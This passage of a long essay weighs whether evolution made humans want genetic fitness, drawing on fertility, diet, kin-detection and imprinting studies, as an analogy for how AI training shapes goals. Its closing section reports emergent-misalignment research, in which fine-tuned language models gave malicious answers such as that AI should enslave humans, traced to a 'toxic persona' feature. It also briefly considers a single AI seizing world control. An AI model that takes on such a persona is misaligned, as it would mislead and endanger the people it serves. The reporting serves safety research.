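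Newer trials have found smaller effects or are still separating the causes. Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, gave 55 adults in England two diets that followed official advice on healthy eating, each for eight weeks. Participants lost 2.1% of their weight on minimally processed food and 1.1% on ultra-processed food, and reported eating about 330 kcal a day less on the minimally processed diet. They also rated its flavor lower, so taste may have mattered more here than in Hall's trial. Most had been eating a lot of ultra-processed food beforehand, and their weight loss on the ultra-processed diet shows that such food need not make people gain weight.

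Hall's follow-up trial compares a minimally processed diet with three ultra-processed ones that differ in energy density and in how much "hyper-palatable" food (food high in certain pairs of nutrients) they contain. Nestle (2024) reports that, in preliminary results, people ate about 1,000 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet that was high in both than on the minimally processed one. Hall told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the full results were still being written up.

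Food processing itself could also have an effect. *Even when calories and nutrients match* (Dolan, 2026) describes a trial in which an ultra-processed meal raised insulin more than an unprocessed meal with nearly the same nutrients. But this finding concerns the body's response to a meal, not how much people eat.

Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*, doubt that the trials show ultra-processed food causes obesity. They think the extra eating in Hall's trial was probably temporary. Intake did fall each day, by about 25 kcal on the ultra-processed diet and 8 kcal on the unprocessed diet. If both trends stayed linear, the gap would close about five weeks after the start. There is no particular reason to expect that, though, and the gap was still 459 kcal in the second week. Ball (2026), in *What if we’ve got ultra-processed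 foods wrong?*, reports that researchers in Denmark, the Netherlands and the UK also found at most weak evidence against processing itself, because the foods in the trials also differed in texture, energy density and familiarity.

This dispute matters a lot for dietary advice but less for the argument from evolution. If the cause is soft, dense food, then people overeat because their sense of fullness evolved with food that was bulkier and took longer to chew. That would still be an evolutionary mismatch, a difference between present and ancestral conditions that makes an evolved trait harmful or useless. But people would be failing to stop eating at the right point, rather than being irresistibly attracted to something new. The trials also measured calories and weight over a few weeks, so they don't show whether the extra food leaves anyone with fewer surviving children.

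### How animals get out of traps

Many animals cope well with new conditions. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* gives the example of Australian bush rats, which react more strongly to an unfamiliar predator if it is closely related to one they know. Some primates have learned to disable hunters' snares.

Learning only helps if an animal finds out that it has made a mistake. The frog leaves the pond before her tadpoles die, so she can't learn to choose a deeper one. Gannets learn to follow fishing boats and eat the discarded fish, which is an easy meal but unsuitable for their chicks. To stop, they would have to learn to avoid something that feels rewarding. In their case learning makes the trap worse, because a gannet's drives determine what counts as a success, and the easy meal satisfies them.

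Selection can correct mismatches with a new environment that animals can't correct by learning. The best-documented examples involve the cane toad, which people brought to Australia in the 1930s and which poisons many of the animals that eat it. *Fitness and Morphology Support Genetic Differentiation Across Different Geographic Scales* recounts Ben Phillips and Richard Shine's finding that some snakes there have evolved smaller heads, which prevent them from swallowing the largest and most poisonous toads. *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion* compared fish from a population that had lived with cane toads for about 60 years with fish that had never met them. Both groups could learn to avoid bad-tasting prey, but when the researchers introduced an unfamiliar kind of bad-tasting prey, only the fish from the population exposed to toads significantly reduced their attacks. With only two populations,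 something other than toads might explain the difference, though the result is what one would expect if selection had improved their learning.

Neither change gave the animals a desire for fitness. The snakes' smaller heads would protect them even if they liked toads as much as ever, and the fish got better at learning about one kind of danger. A different poisonous animal could poison them again.

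Selection can also fail to act in time. Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, selected spider mites for their choice of host plant over ten generations and measured how well the mites did on each plant before and after. The mites preferred cucumber to tomato both at the start and at the end, though by the end this preference had become bad for their fitness. Kruitwagen, Beukeboom and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of parasitoid host preference and performance*, simulated wasps that lay eggs in an invading insect whose defenses kill the wasps' young. A wasp population can evolve to avoid the new host or to survive inside it, and may die out if it does neither.

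### Empty rewards and harmful ones

These cases include two different failures, though people often use them interchangeably as evidence that evolved drives go wrong. In some cases, an animal satisfies a drive but doesn't get the usual benefit. A person who drinks a calorie-free soda enjoys the sweetness without getting any energy from it, and sex with contraception is similar. In others, pursuing the drive does damage. The insect that lays its eggs on a road loses offspring that could have hatched in the river, and the snake that swallows a large toad dies.

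The same behavior can be mildly harmful or fatal, depending on the surroundings. A male beetle that tries to mate with a bottle only wastes time if there are no ants nearby, but if there are, they kill it. Even the wasted time reduces its chances of reproducing, because it could have been looking for a female.

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training does not instill its objective needs only the empty kind. If a creature still enjoys sweetness when it knows that no energy comes with it, then energy was not all it wanted, whether or not the sweetener harms it. The creature's knowledge matters because a mistake reveals little about what a creature wants. A mayfly that really did want offspring, but couldn't tell a road from a river, would also lay its eggs on the road, and a more intelligent creature with the same goal would not. The soda drinker is better evidence than the mayfly because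 better information would not change what they enjoy.

Their further claim, that such an AI would be disastrous, does depend on harm, but evolutionary traps don't illustrate the kind of harm it requires. An AI that satisfied its drives in a useless but harmless way would be a failed product. To be dangerous, it would have to pursue them competently and at other people's expense. Trapped animals mostly harm themselves, which limits the damage because those that fall for the trap leave fewer descendants. An AI that competently satisfied its drives need not harm itself, so the people it harmed could not count on a similar correction.

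## Do people today still pursue genetic fitness?

Unlike a mayfly that lays its eggs on asphalt, a couple who use a condom know they are preventing pregnancy, so their behavior can reveal a good deal about what they want. But the evidence is mixed, because most people want children and some go to great trouble to have them.

People might want children to raise, children who carry their genes, or as many copies of their genes as possible. The table lists several choices and shows which of these desires each one would satisfy.

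| | Children to raise | Genetic children | As many gene copies as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a child | Yes | No | No |
| Having two genetic children and stopping, though one could support more | Yes | Yes | No |
| Donating sperm to many strangers | No | Yes | Yes |

Only a wish for as many gene copies as possible comes close to wanting inclusive fitness, which also counts copies that spread through relatives.

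### Fertility and contraception

Women now have an average of 2.25 children, down from 3.31 in 1990, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself, or slightly more where many children die. By 2024, 131 of the world's 237 countries and areas, home to 68% of all people, were below 2.1 (N-IUSSP's *Did you know?*).

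The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think humanity's overall fertility rate has now probably fallen below replacement too. The UN's central projection puts this two decades away, but 37 countries have recently recorded about 9% fewer births than the UN expected (Aris 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). The US rate is at a record low of 1.6 (Chamie 2026, *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States*). In Singapore, one of the richest countries in Asia, the rate was 0.87 in 2025.

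Very few people today try to have as many children as they could raise. Populations that do not deliberately limit births average about six children per woman, and most couples in rich countries could keep six children alive to adulthood. If everyone else has two, a couple with six triples its genetic contribution in one generation, and after four generations of this its contribution would be 81 times as large.

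Helping relatives does not make up for having fewer children. By Hamilton's rule, someone who has two fewer children in order to help a full sibling breaks even only if the sibling has four more as a result. Where most families have one or two children, that hardly ever happens.

Contraception is part of the explanation. In 2021, 874 million of the 1.9 billion women aged 15 to 49 used modern methods, according to WHO's *Family planning/contraception methods* (2025). The number of users has doubled since 1990, according to UN Geneva's *Around 224 million women still don’t access family planning* (2025). *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists an "adaptive lag" hypothesis, which holds that selection never shaped human psychology to choose the best family size. Our ancestors wanted sex and cared for the children that followed, but those motives no longer produce large families once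 people can have sex without conceiving.

However, fertility began to fall long before the pill. It was dropping across most of Europe, North America and Australia between 1880 and 1920, and in France from around the start of the nineteenth century, according to *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002). Couples then had less reliable methods, such as withdrawal and abstinence, and many must have wanted smaller families enough to use them.

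People today also say they want small families. Gulf News' *Global fertility crisis* reports a survey of 14,000 people by the UN's population agency, in which most gave two or three children as their ideal. Many have fewer, and blame the cost of living, insecure work or the lack of a suitable partner. But even if everyone had the number they wanted, families would be less than half the size of those in populations that do not limit births. Contraception makes it easier for people to have the number of children they want.

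Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick doubt that any of the usual explanations accounts for the recent decline, which has been steepest in poor and middle-income countries. They suggest that modern life makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they add that small changes have large effects because "Children come in integers". If ten women would have 18 children between them, but five each decide to have one fewer, the average falls from 1.8 to 1.3. The blog's own comment puts more weight on birth control, which in practice became available much more slowly than simple accounts suggest.

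### Do small families pay off later?

Small families could still serve fitness if the children in them did much better. Suppose a couple's two children each have two children, giving the couple four grandchildren. A third child would increase that number unless dividing the parents' money and attention three ways reduced the average for each child by more than a third, to below 4/3. If it did, a couple who stopped at two would be like a bird that lays fewer eggs than it could because it can feed only so many chicks. According to *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, many evolutionary demographers have argued that modern low fertility may be adaptive in this way.

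In 1995, Hillard Kaplan and colleagues tested whether having fewer children leads to more grandchildren, using data on about 7,000 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. The children of men with larger families had less education and lower incomes, but small families did not lead to more grandchildren. *Is There a Stabilizing Selection Around Average Fertility in Modern Human Populations?* reported a similar result. Its samples included West Point's class of 1950, retired American noncommissioned officers and German physicians, each with two generations of data, and European royalty with four. The people who had the most children also had the most long-term descendants, and there was no sign that each additional child added fewer descendants than the one before.

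Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson followed the descendants of about 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. The Royal Society's *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success* (2012) reports that descendants of people with small families had more social and economic success for up to four generations, but there were fewer of them.

None of these studies was an experiment. As with the great tits of Wytham, comparing different parents can mislead, because couples who can afford more children may have more of them and also leave them better off. That could hide a drop in each child's fertility when a particular couple has another child. Biologists could test for this in birds by moving chicks between nests, but nobody can do the same with human families. Four generations may also be too few if wealth protects a family through a famine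 or war that comes once in several centuries. Still, for a third child to bring a couple no more grandchildren, each child's fertility would have to fall by at least a third, and the studies found nothing close to that.

Kaplan and colleagues' 2002 paper explains why the way people adjust family size might once have served fitness but no longer does. Foragers had almost no wealth outside their own bodies. How soon a woman conceived again depended on how well she ate and how long she breastfed, so a better food supply led to more births whether or not anyone wanted them. People also evolved to put more effort into learning, and into teaching their children, when skills brought larger rewards. This effort used up food and brought in food, and food also governed fertility.

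Money broke this connection, since a higher salary does not make a woman ovulate more often. It also increased the rewards for skill, so people now spend many years on their own education and then want to spend a great deal on each child. With a fixed budget, parents who double what they spend per child can afford half as many. Some people who delay having children can no longer have as many as they planned, and contraception prevents the unplanned births in other families that would once have made up the difference.

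Kaplan and colleagues found support for parts of this account in a national survey and in the Albuquerque data. They did not consider their tests definitive, because they had run some of the analyses before forming the hypotheses. If the account is right, parents who save for college instead of having a third child are acting on an evolved concern for their children's success. That concern is also a proxy for genetic fitness, and acting on it in a modern economy can leave parents with fewer descendants.

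### Richer men and their children

In nonindustrial societies, men with higher status tend to have more children. This link survives in a weaker form in some industrial societies, where men with higher incomes tend to have more children. Daniel Nettle and Thomas Pollet reported in 2008 that this was true of British men, mainly because poorer men were more likely to have no children. British women with higher incomes had fewer children. Rosemary Hopcroft found in a 2006 analysis of American survey data that high-income men had more biological children than low-income men or high-income women.

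Swedish military records allow a more careful comparison, though of ability rather than income. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compared brothers using test scores from 18 cohorts of conscripts, which removes many differences in family background. Men in the lowest category of scores had 0.58 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, and men in the highest category had 0.14 more.

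Most of that gap lies at the bottom of the scale, as it does with income in Britain. It seems to arise more because less successful men have trouble finding partners or supporting a family than because successful men try to have many children. A rich man who wanted to maximize his gene copies could have far more than an extra 0.14 of a child. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about tyrants on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, observing that most never tried to use their power to have thousands of children.

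These findings suggest that men who pursue status and also want children still tend to have slightly more children. A proxy such as status can remain partly correlated with fitness even when nobody is aiming at fitness, so the findings are weak evidence about whether men want genetic children in particular.

### Children or genes?

Many infertile couples go through several rounds of in vitro fertilization, which is expensive and often fails, before they consider donated eggs or sperm or adoption. This suggests that they care about having genetic children. But they may also prefer treatment because adoption can be slow and uncertain, or because they want a pregnancy and a newborn baby. A woman who chooses a donated egg over adoption, for example, has no genetic link to the child but still experiences pregnancy. Couples who stop treatment after one healthy baby wanted a child, perhaps a genetic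 one, but were not trying to maximize their genetic fitness.

Martin Smith and colleagues examined 1,000 wills from British Columbia and reported in 1987 that people left more to close relatives than to distant ones. This is roughly what inclusive fitness predicts, but people also usually know their close relatives better and love them more. They also leave a great deal to their spouses, who are not normally genetic relatives. This does not clearly count against a concern for genes, because a surviving spouse may pass the money on to the couple's children. The wills are therefore evidence of evolved family affections, which could produce the same pattern in people who know nothing about genes.

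Stepfamilies present a similar problem. Anderson, Kaplan and Lancaster (1999), in *Paternal Care by Genetic Fathers and Stepfathers I*, propose that a man's care for a child depends partly on how it affects the child and partly on how it affects his relationship with the mother. A man might therefore look after a stepchild because it helps his marriage, and neglect a genetic child after a divorce because caring for it no longer does. He may also love the children he lives with. We can't tell from either case how much he values his genes for their own sake.

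Sperm donation is a clearer test of whether men want as many gene copies as possible, because it offers genetic children with almost no effort or expense. A man with that goal should be willing to pay to donate, yet sperm banks have to pay donors. This is strong evidence that most men don't have the goal, but much weaker evidence that they don't want genetic children, since a man may want to raise the children he fathers. Payments to egg donors are less informative, because egg donation requires hormone injections and a medical procedure, and a woman might expect compensation for these even if she liked the idea of having genetic children she didn't know.

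A few men seek very many offspring. In April 2023 a court in The Hague ordered a Dutch man who had fathered at least 550 children to stop donating sperm to new prospective parents. In 2018 a court in Bangkok gave a wealthy Japanese man custody of 13 children he had fathered through surrogates. Such behavior would fit a desire to spread one's genes, but it is also consistent with other motives. The Dutch donor's lawyer told the court that his client wanted to help people who could not otherwise conceive, and a man who hires surrogates may want to raise a large family.

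Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a few people may care about spreading their genes, but suspect that some men who seem to care are really competing with other men. They write that if children without DNA became common, these men might compete over how many of those children they had.

They try to separate the child from the genes entirely with a thought experiment in which a treatment prevents every illness by replacing the child's DNA. They expect nearly all parents to accept it eventually, because people have accepted earlier technologies that gave them more of what they enjoy, including sex without reproduction.

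This is a plausible prediction about what parents would do, but even if it is right, it shows only that parents value their child's health more than the DNA. A better test would be to offer the replacement with no medical benefit. Parents who refused might care a little about their child's DNA, or they might just dislike pointless procedures. The experiment also preserves the child's personality and presumably the family resemblance, which may be what people mean when they say they want a child of their own. It still makes a strong case that few parents mainly want to copy their genes, since a parent who did would refuse the treatment however healthy it made the child.

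### Eight billion people

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, thinks this way of judging the matter is mistaken. Cannell argues in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue with a critic, that one should look at the species as a whole. There are about eight billion people, and Cannell estimates that humans have outdone a typical great ape species by a factor of more than 10,000. People did this by following their own desires. Cannell reasons that if those desires had differed from fitness in an important way, humans would not score so highly on fitness.

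Cannell does not think individuals without children count against his view. In many species only a small fraction of animals ever reproduce, and evolution works by trying many variants, most of which do badly. A population can therefore be very fit even if almost none of its members aim at fitness. Cannell adds that a brain running on 20 watts could not calculate what would maximize fitness, so a collection of proxies is the best design available.

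The critic replies that failing to reproduce is different from choosing not to when one easily could. An animal that dies young or loses every fight may have had no chance to reproduce, but many childless people know they could have had children if they had tried. The critic also objects to counting success that was only a side effect. People developed farming and medicine because they wanted food and health. The population grew for a while as a result, and with it the number of copies of human DNA, but that does not show that anyone wanted the copies. The critic says one has to judge what people want by what they do once they have the power to choose.

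Natural selection works on differences between people, so humanity as a whole cannot do well or badly by its criterion, however large the population grows. If every couple had four surviving children instead of two, the population would double each generation, but no gene would become more common relative to its alternatives. Cannell considers competition within the species irrelevant unless it leads to a different measure on which humans do badly. It does lead to one, which is how many gene copies a person leaves compared with others. People who choose to have fewer children than they could raise do badly on that measure.

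The human population could also shrink. If the whole world had the current American rate of 1.6 births per woman and needed 2.1 to replace itself, each generation would be about 76% as large as the one before. After 34 generations, or roughly a thousand years, the population would be about 10,000 times smaller, and Cannell's margin over the apes would be gone. Cannell calls such arguments speculation because the decline has not happened. The critic answers that we can already see what people want, and can reasonably predict from it what they will do as they gain more control over the future. The critic seems right about what people want, though the thousand years of constant fertility is an illustration rather than a forecast.

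Cannell's argument is better at showing that proxies can work well for a long time. Driven by hunger, lust and love for their children, humans went from being a rare African ape to living on every continent. But Cannell concedes that this is reassuring partly because it averages over a large population with varied desires, and that the reassurance would not apply if one AI suddenly took control of the world. Cannell compares that case to a single medieval person gaining magical power over everything, and gives a 50–90% chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well by the standard of fitness, while acknowledging that this leaves a high risk of disaster.

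The critic also changed position, and no longer thinks it makes much sense to call humans "misaligned with evolution", because evolution does not plan and has no utility function for humans to match. The critic still maintains that selection kept traits that spread genes and produced people who try to do other things. Cannell's objection does not refute this version of the claim, which is enough to show that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce a mind that wants another.

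### Is low fertility a passing lag?

Natural selection still acts on people, because they differ in how many children they have and some of the differences are genetic. In a 2023 study of 785,604 people of European ancestry, Iain Mathieson and colleagues found 43 regions of the genome associated with how many children people had or with childlessness. Some of these regions are involved in the timing of puberty, sex hormones or menopause. One variant, in genes that help the body process fatty acids, has been under selection for thousands of years and still is.

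If a tendency to have more children is partly inherited, selection could in time reverse the decline in fertility. Suppose people have two children on average, with a variance of two. Someone with four children contributes twice as many people to the next generation as someone with two. Weighted by number of children, the average parent therefore has (2 + 2<sup>2</sup>)/2 = 3 children, one more than the average person. If a tenth of that difference passes to the next generation through genes, average fertility would rise by 0.1 children per generation, other things being equal. At that rate, it would take five generations, or about 150 years, to get from 1.6 back to 2.1.

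Social conditions will probably keep changing, and those changes could easily outweigh selection for higher fertility for a long time. Worldwide, fertility fell by more than one child per woman between 1990 and 2024, much too fast for genetic change to be the cause. Global Issues' *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025) reports that once a country's rate drops below replacement, and especially to 1.5 or less, it tends to stay low despite government incentives. The projections it cites put the world rate at 1.8 in 2100. This doesn't rule out a recovery over several centuries, since no country has had very low fertility for more than a few generations.

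Family sizes could fully recover without anyone wanting fitness, because selection would favor any inherited tendency that led to more children under modern conditions, such as a stronger delight in babies, a dislike of contraception or carelessness in using it. Cannell's critic suggests that, given enough time, evolution would make people pursue fitness more deliberately, and that this may already be happening. But the donor with 550 children has passed on whatever inherited traits contributed to his behavior, whether they made him want descendants or only made him enjoy being needed. Any of these tendencies could restore large families, and a later technology could then separate that tendency from reproduction, as contraception did with sex.

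## Could genes have attached a desire to a concept the brain had learned?

People learn many concepts that are not in their genes, such as "grandchild" and "cousin". A strong desire attached to a few of these would have come much closer to a desire for inclusive fitness than hunger does. The genes would not have needed to encode the concepts themselves, only some way of identifying them in the brain.

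### Building a concept and selecting one

Suppose selection favors a fear of wolves. To build the concept of a wolf from scratch, genes would have to specify how wolves look, sound and smell in terms of signals from the eyes, ears and nose. But an animal that lives near wolves will learn to recognize them anyway, so the genes need only specify which of its concepts it should fear. If it has a million numbered concepts, specifying one takes log<sub>2</sub>(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, which ten letters of DNA can carry. This conditional description length is the same for every concept on the list, so "inclusive fitness" would take no more bits than "sweet".

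Genes could use a number to locate a learned concept only if the same number led to that concept in every brain. You can't use one library's shelf number to find the same book in another library that shelves books in the order they arrive.

A mechanism of this kind also works only if the brain has learned the concept. Our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, so no such mechanism could have made them want it. But they did know about children and relatives, so we can still ask why genes did not give people a stronger desire for many descendants.

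### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, who argued against Soares that complexity depends on the learner, thinks that genes have no way to locate most learned concepts in the brain. Turner compares this to the problem facing a developer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will probably learn what a tree is, but nobody knows before training which circuits will represent trees, so nobody can write a program in advance that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are. The human cortex, the brain's outer layer, probably also starts out largely random and learns its concepts from experience. If so, genes cannot build a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death, their family or another person's higher status.

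Unlike learned concepts, signals from the senses arrive at predictable places in the brain, so genes could build a crude detector for cute faces, connect it to the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye, and have it trigger a feeling of reward. Turner concludes that inborn motives depend on fairly simple circuits like this one, and that more abstract values develop from them through learning.

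Turner argues against the idea that concepts form in roughly the same places in everyone, which would let genes locate the concept of a person relative to, say, the areas that detect shapes. People who are blind from birth use their brains very differently, so a circuit connected to the usual place would miss their concept of a person, yet they care about other people as much as anyone does.

Turner at first gave less than a 4% chance that selection had produced a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people. After a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Turner put the chance that genes can detect several interesting kinds of thought at about 8%. Turner lowered that estimate to 3% in August 2022, partly because of a 1950s debate about whether chicks are born with a tendency to peck. One side in the debate traced pecking to movements that chicks make inside the egg.

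In October 2024 Turner raised the estimate to 30% because of gradient routing, a way of training a neural network so that what it learns from certain data is stored in a chosen part of the network. If genes can similarly steer some kinds of learning to particular areas of the cortex, they could target what is learned there by its location. Turner considers this possible but does not claim that it happens. Given the size of the revision, Turner's original argument is better evidence that attaching a desire to a learned concept is difficult than that it is impossible.

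### Picking out a concept by examples

Genes might not need to specify where the brain stores a concept if they could pick it out by examples. In one reply to Turner, a genome encodes the equivalent of a few pictures of trees, and the developing brain connects a motive to whichever cells respond most strongly to them. The same method might work for death, which follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves a lion unable to attack. These examples would only have to fit the concept of death better than they fit any other concept in the brain.

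If each example rules out half of the remaining concepts, 20 examples are enough to single out one concept in a million. Even if each example took 1,000 bits to encode, all 20 would fit in 10,000 letters of DNA, a tiny part of the genome. But if each example rules out only 1% of the remaining concepts, nearly 1,400 are needed. No number of examples can distinguish two concepts that fit them all equally well. "Having many descendants" and "having sex and loving the children that follow" would have fitted nearly all the same ancestral examples.

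Another critic in the same discussion doubts that this works even for death. Children often have to be told that death is not a long sleep, and cultures understand it differently. People might also dread death because it prevents everything else they want. The defender answers that the examples only need to pick out what these ideas share, such as that the dead can no longer do much. This seems possible, but nobody in the discussion identifies a circuit that works this way, and the critic's explanation of the fear of death does not need one.

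An evolutionary psychologist makes a different objection, that genes never have to locate anything in the brain. Genes build spines and retinas without scanning them, because variants that happen to build better ones spread. That is true, but a spine does not have to connect to something that forms in a different place in each person, as a desire for a learned concept would. Selection can produce a mechanism only if a series of small, useful changes leads to it, and Turner's argument is about whether such a series exists.

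Desires also attach to concepts that no gene specifies. People can come to love a particular river or neighbor, for example, because of pleasant experiences with them. Genes affect this process by determining which experiences are pleasant.

### Chicks that follow a red box

Newly hatched chicks stay close to their mother and soon learn to tell her from other hens. Biologists call this filial imprinting. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) distinguishes two processes. In the first, chicks approach anything with the features of a head and face, even if they have never seen one before. This attraction is so crude that they will approach a stuffed polecat, a predator. In the second, they learn the features of whatever they are near in their first few days. Fifteen minutes with a rotating, lit-up red box can make a chick prefer it to a blue cylinder for at least two days.

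According to *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, damage to one region of the forebrain eliminates learned preferences for artificial objects such as colored boxes, but only weakens the preference for a stuffed jungle fowl, which resembles the chicken's presumed ancestor.

Genes therefore do not have to locate the concept of "mother" in a chick's brain. It seems to be enough for them to draw the chick toward faces and connect its urge to follow with a region that stores what it sees at the right age. In nature, this leads the chick to follow its mother, because she is usually there.

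What an animal learns can even be fairly abstract. McCabe describes ducklings that imprinted on a pair of objects with the same shape. Given two new pairs, they preferred the one whose shapes matched. Ducklings that had imprinted on a mismatched pair preferred a mismatched one. Ducklings may have an inborn ability to notice sameness, but their genes did not determine whether they would prefer matching or mismatched pairs.

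Imprinting shows that genes can attach a drive to something learned. This requires little genetic information because the genes do not specify the object in detail, which is also why an animal can imprint on a red box instead of its mother.

### How people recognize siblings

People seem to use a similar method to decide whom to treat as a brother or sister. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, propose that the brain keeps an estimate of how closely related each familiar person is, and that this estimate affects both willingness to help that person and sexual aversion to them. They argue that people could not have learned from experience which cues indicate relatedness, because that would have required already knowing who their relatives were.

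The researchers predicted two cues. One is seeing your own mother care for the other child as a newborn, which only an older sibling can do. The other is how long the two of you lived together while your parents were looking after you. The researchers asked more than 600 people how much they helped each sibling, how disgusted they would be by sex with that sibling, and how wrong they considered incest between other people's siblings.

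People who had not seen their mother with their sibling as a newborn helped that sibling more, felt more disgust at incest and judged it more harshly if they had lived with the sibling for longer. In people who had seen their mother with the newborn, altruism and aversion were high, and the number of years together did not predict any of the measures. The table shows the correlations with altruism in 128 pairs where the participant was the older sibling.

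| Cue | Correlation with altruism | After controlling for the other cue |
|---|---|---|
| Saw their mother care for the newborn | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Years living together | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The result most relevant to Turner's argument is that years of living together predicted altruism and aversion better than participants' beliefs about whether a sibling was genetically related to them. Living together predicted both even for siblings whom participants believed to be adopted or step-siblings. Like the adults who had grown up together in kibbutzim, these participants could know that someone was not a relative and still react to them as a relative. If genes had attached these feelings to the learned concept of a genetic sibling, beliefs about relatedness should have mattered more.

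But the feelings do attach to something learned, a particular person. No gene could specify what your sister will look like, so the brain has to learn to recognize her and then connect the estimate of relatedness to her. That estimate plays roughly the role of *r* in Hamilton's rule. So selection seems to have built part of the inclusive fitness calculation into people who had no concept of inclusive fitness.

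These results are correlations, and later work is mixed. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* also found that living together mattered more than genetic relatedness. But *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* found that disgust and moral judgment were associated with years spent with a sibling of the same sex but not of the other sex. Lieberman and colleagues had found the opposite for moral judgment. The later study had too little data to explain the difference.

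### Could a god have made people want fitness?

In one thought experiment, a god tries to make people care about inclusive fitness above all else. The god has unlimited power over who lives and reproduces but is only as clever as people are today, so it does not know how to rewire a brain directly. The thought experiment covers four plans.

The god might begin by punishing people who pursue proxies, for example by making anyone who uses a condom permanently infertile. This would strengthen selection that already acts against contraception, since people who use it have fewer children. The added pressure might produce a dislike of condoms, which is just another drive. Some people would even welcome the infertility, since some already choose to have vasectomies.

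Another plan is to raise children in a culture that treats spreading one's genes as the highest good. People might then pursue fitness only for approval, and stop when the culture changed. Sincere believers might still reinterpret the goal. For example, someone who reflected that all life has a common ancestor could decide to increase the number of living things of any kind.

The god could instead try to breed an inborn sense of fitness. It asks couples before sex whether they will conceive, then clones many of those who are right and kills many of those who are wrong. It uses time travel to keep fear of the question from affecting their behavior. Once people can sense the answer, the god favors those who have sex only when they will conceive. After many generations this might produce people who love reproductive sex, but they would not necessarily care about nieces or grandchildren.

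The last plan combines selection with learning. Babies don't know what gender is, but they learn, and most later become attracted to one gender. The god might similarly breed people with a "slot" for the concept of inclusive fitness, so that they value it once they learn what it is. For perhaps thousands of generations, it would maintain a society where understanding and pursuing fitness makes people very attractive. But people could pursue fitness to gain status and partners, and abandon it when something else worked better.

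These failures are predictions, and the one for the last plan is the least certain. Imprinting shows that selection can produce a slot, and ducklings show that a slot can hold a relation. But a slot is filled by whatever usually arrives at the right time. The god would have to ensure that this was fitness and not, for example, whatever one's elders praise. In a society where the elders always praise fitness, selection would not favor one over the other.

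### Concepts that language models already have

A large language model is first trained to predict huge amounts of text, a stage called pre-training. It can then define inclusive fitness and describe what people value before anyone has trained it to act on either. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* calls this a notable difference from natural selection, which could not point human motives directly at fitness. It argues that because AI systems have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness so early, those concepts are more likely to end up structuring what the systems want.

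Some of the best evidence that training can attach behavior to such a concept comes from a case where the concept was a bad one. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They further trained, or fine-tuned, OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, compared with none before. With the later GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

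Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the apparent intent behind the code. The effect also appeared in a model that had only been pre-trained, so it does not depend on earlier training to be a well-behaved assistant.

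Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into many features, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. One feature that became more active after the fine-tuning normally responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original model give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models give fewer of them.

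The sparse autoencoder had 2.1 million features, so specifying one takes about 21 bits. But gradient descent can strengthen a useful feature without a list of features, and without anyone knowing where that feature is, because it calculates how each of the model's internal numbers affects the loss. This gives developers a way around Turner's problem.

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning. A score for each answer carries far less information than a written example, so they infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found stories about villains and domination.

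In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf had a model read the same text after two different instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. Because the text was the same, the differences in internal activity reflected how the model represented the speaker. Removing these differences throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random set of the same size had no effect. Adding the speaker differences to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

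That is strong evidence for this one model, but the removal also kept it from learning the bad advice, so it may have prevented the learning altogether and not just its spread. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the contrast between kinds of code. Models trained on insecure code gave 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers, and those trained on the educational version gave 4.5–8.0%.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) generalizes the idea. It proposes that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. On this account, developers mostly select a character rather than build one.

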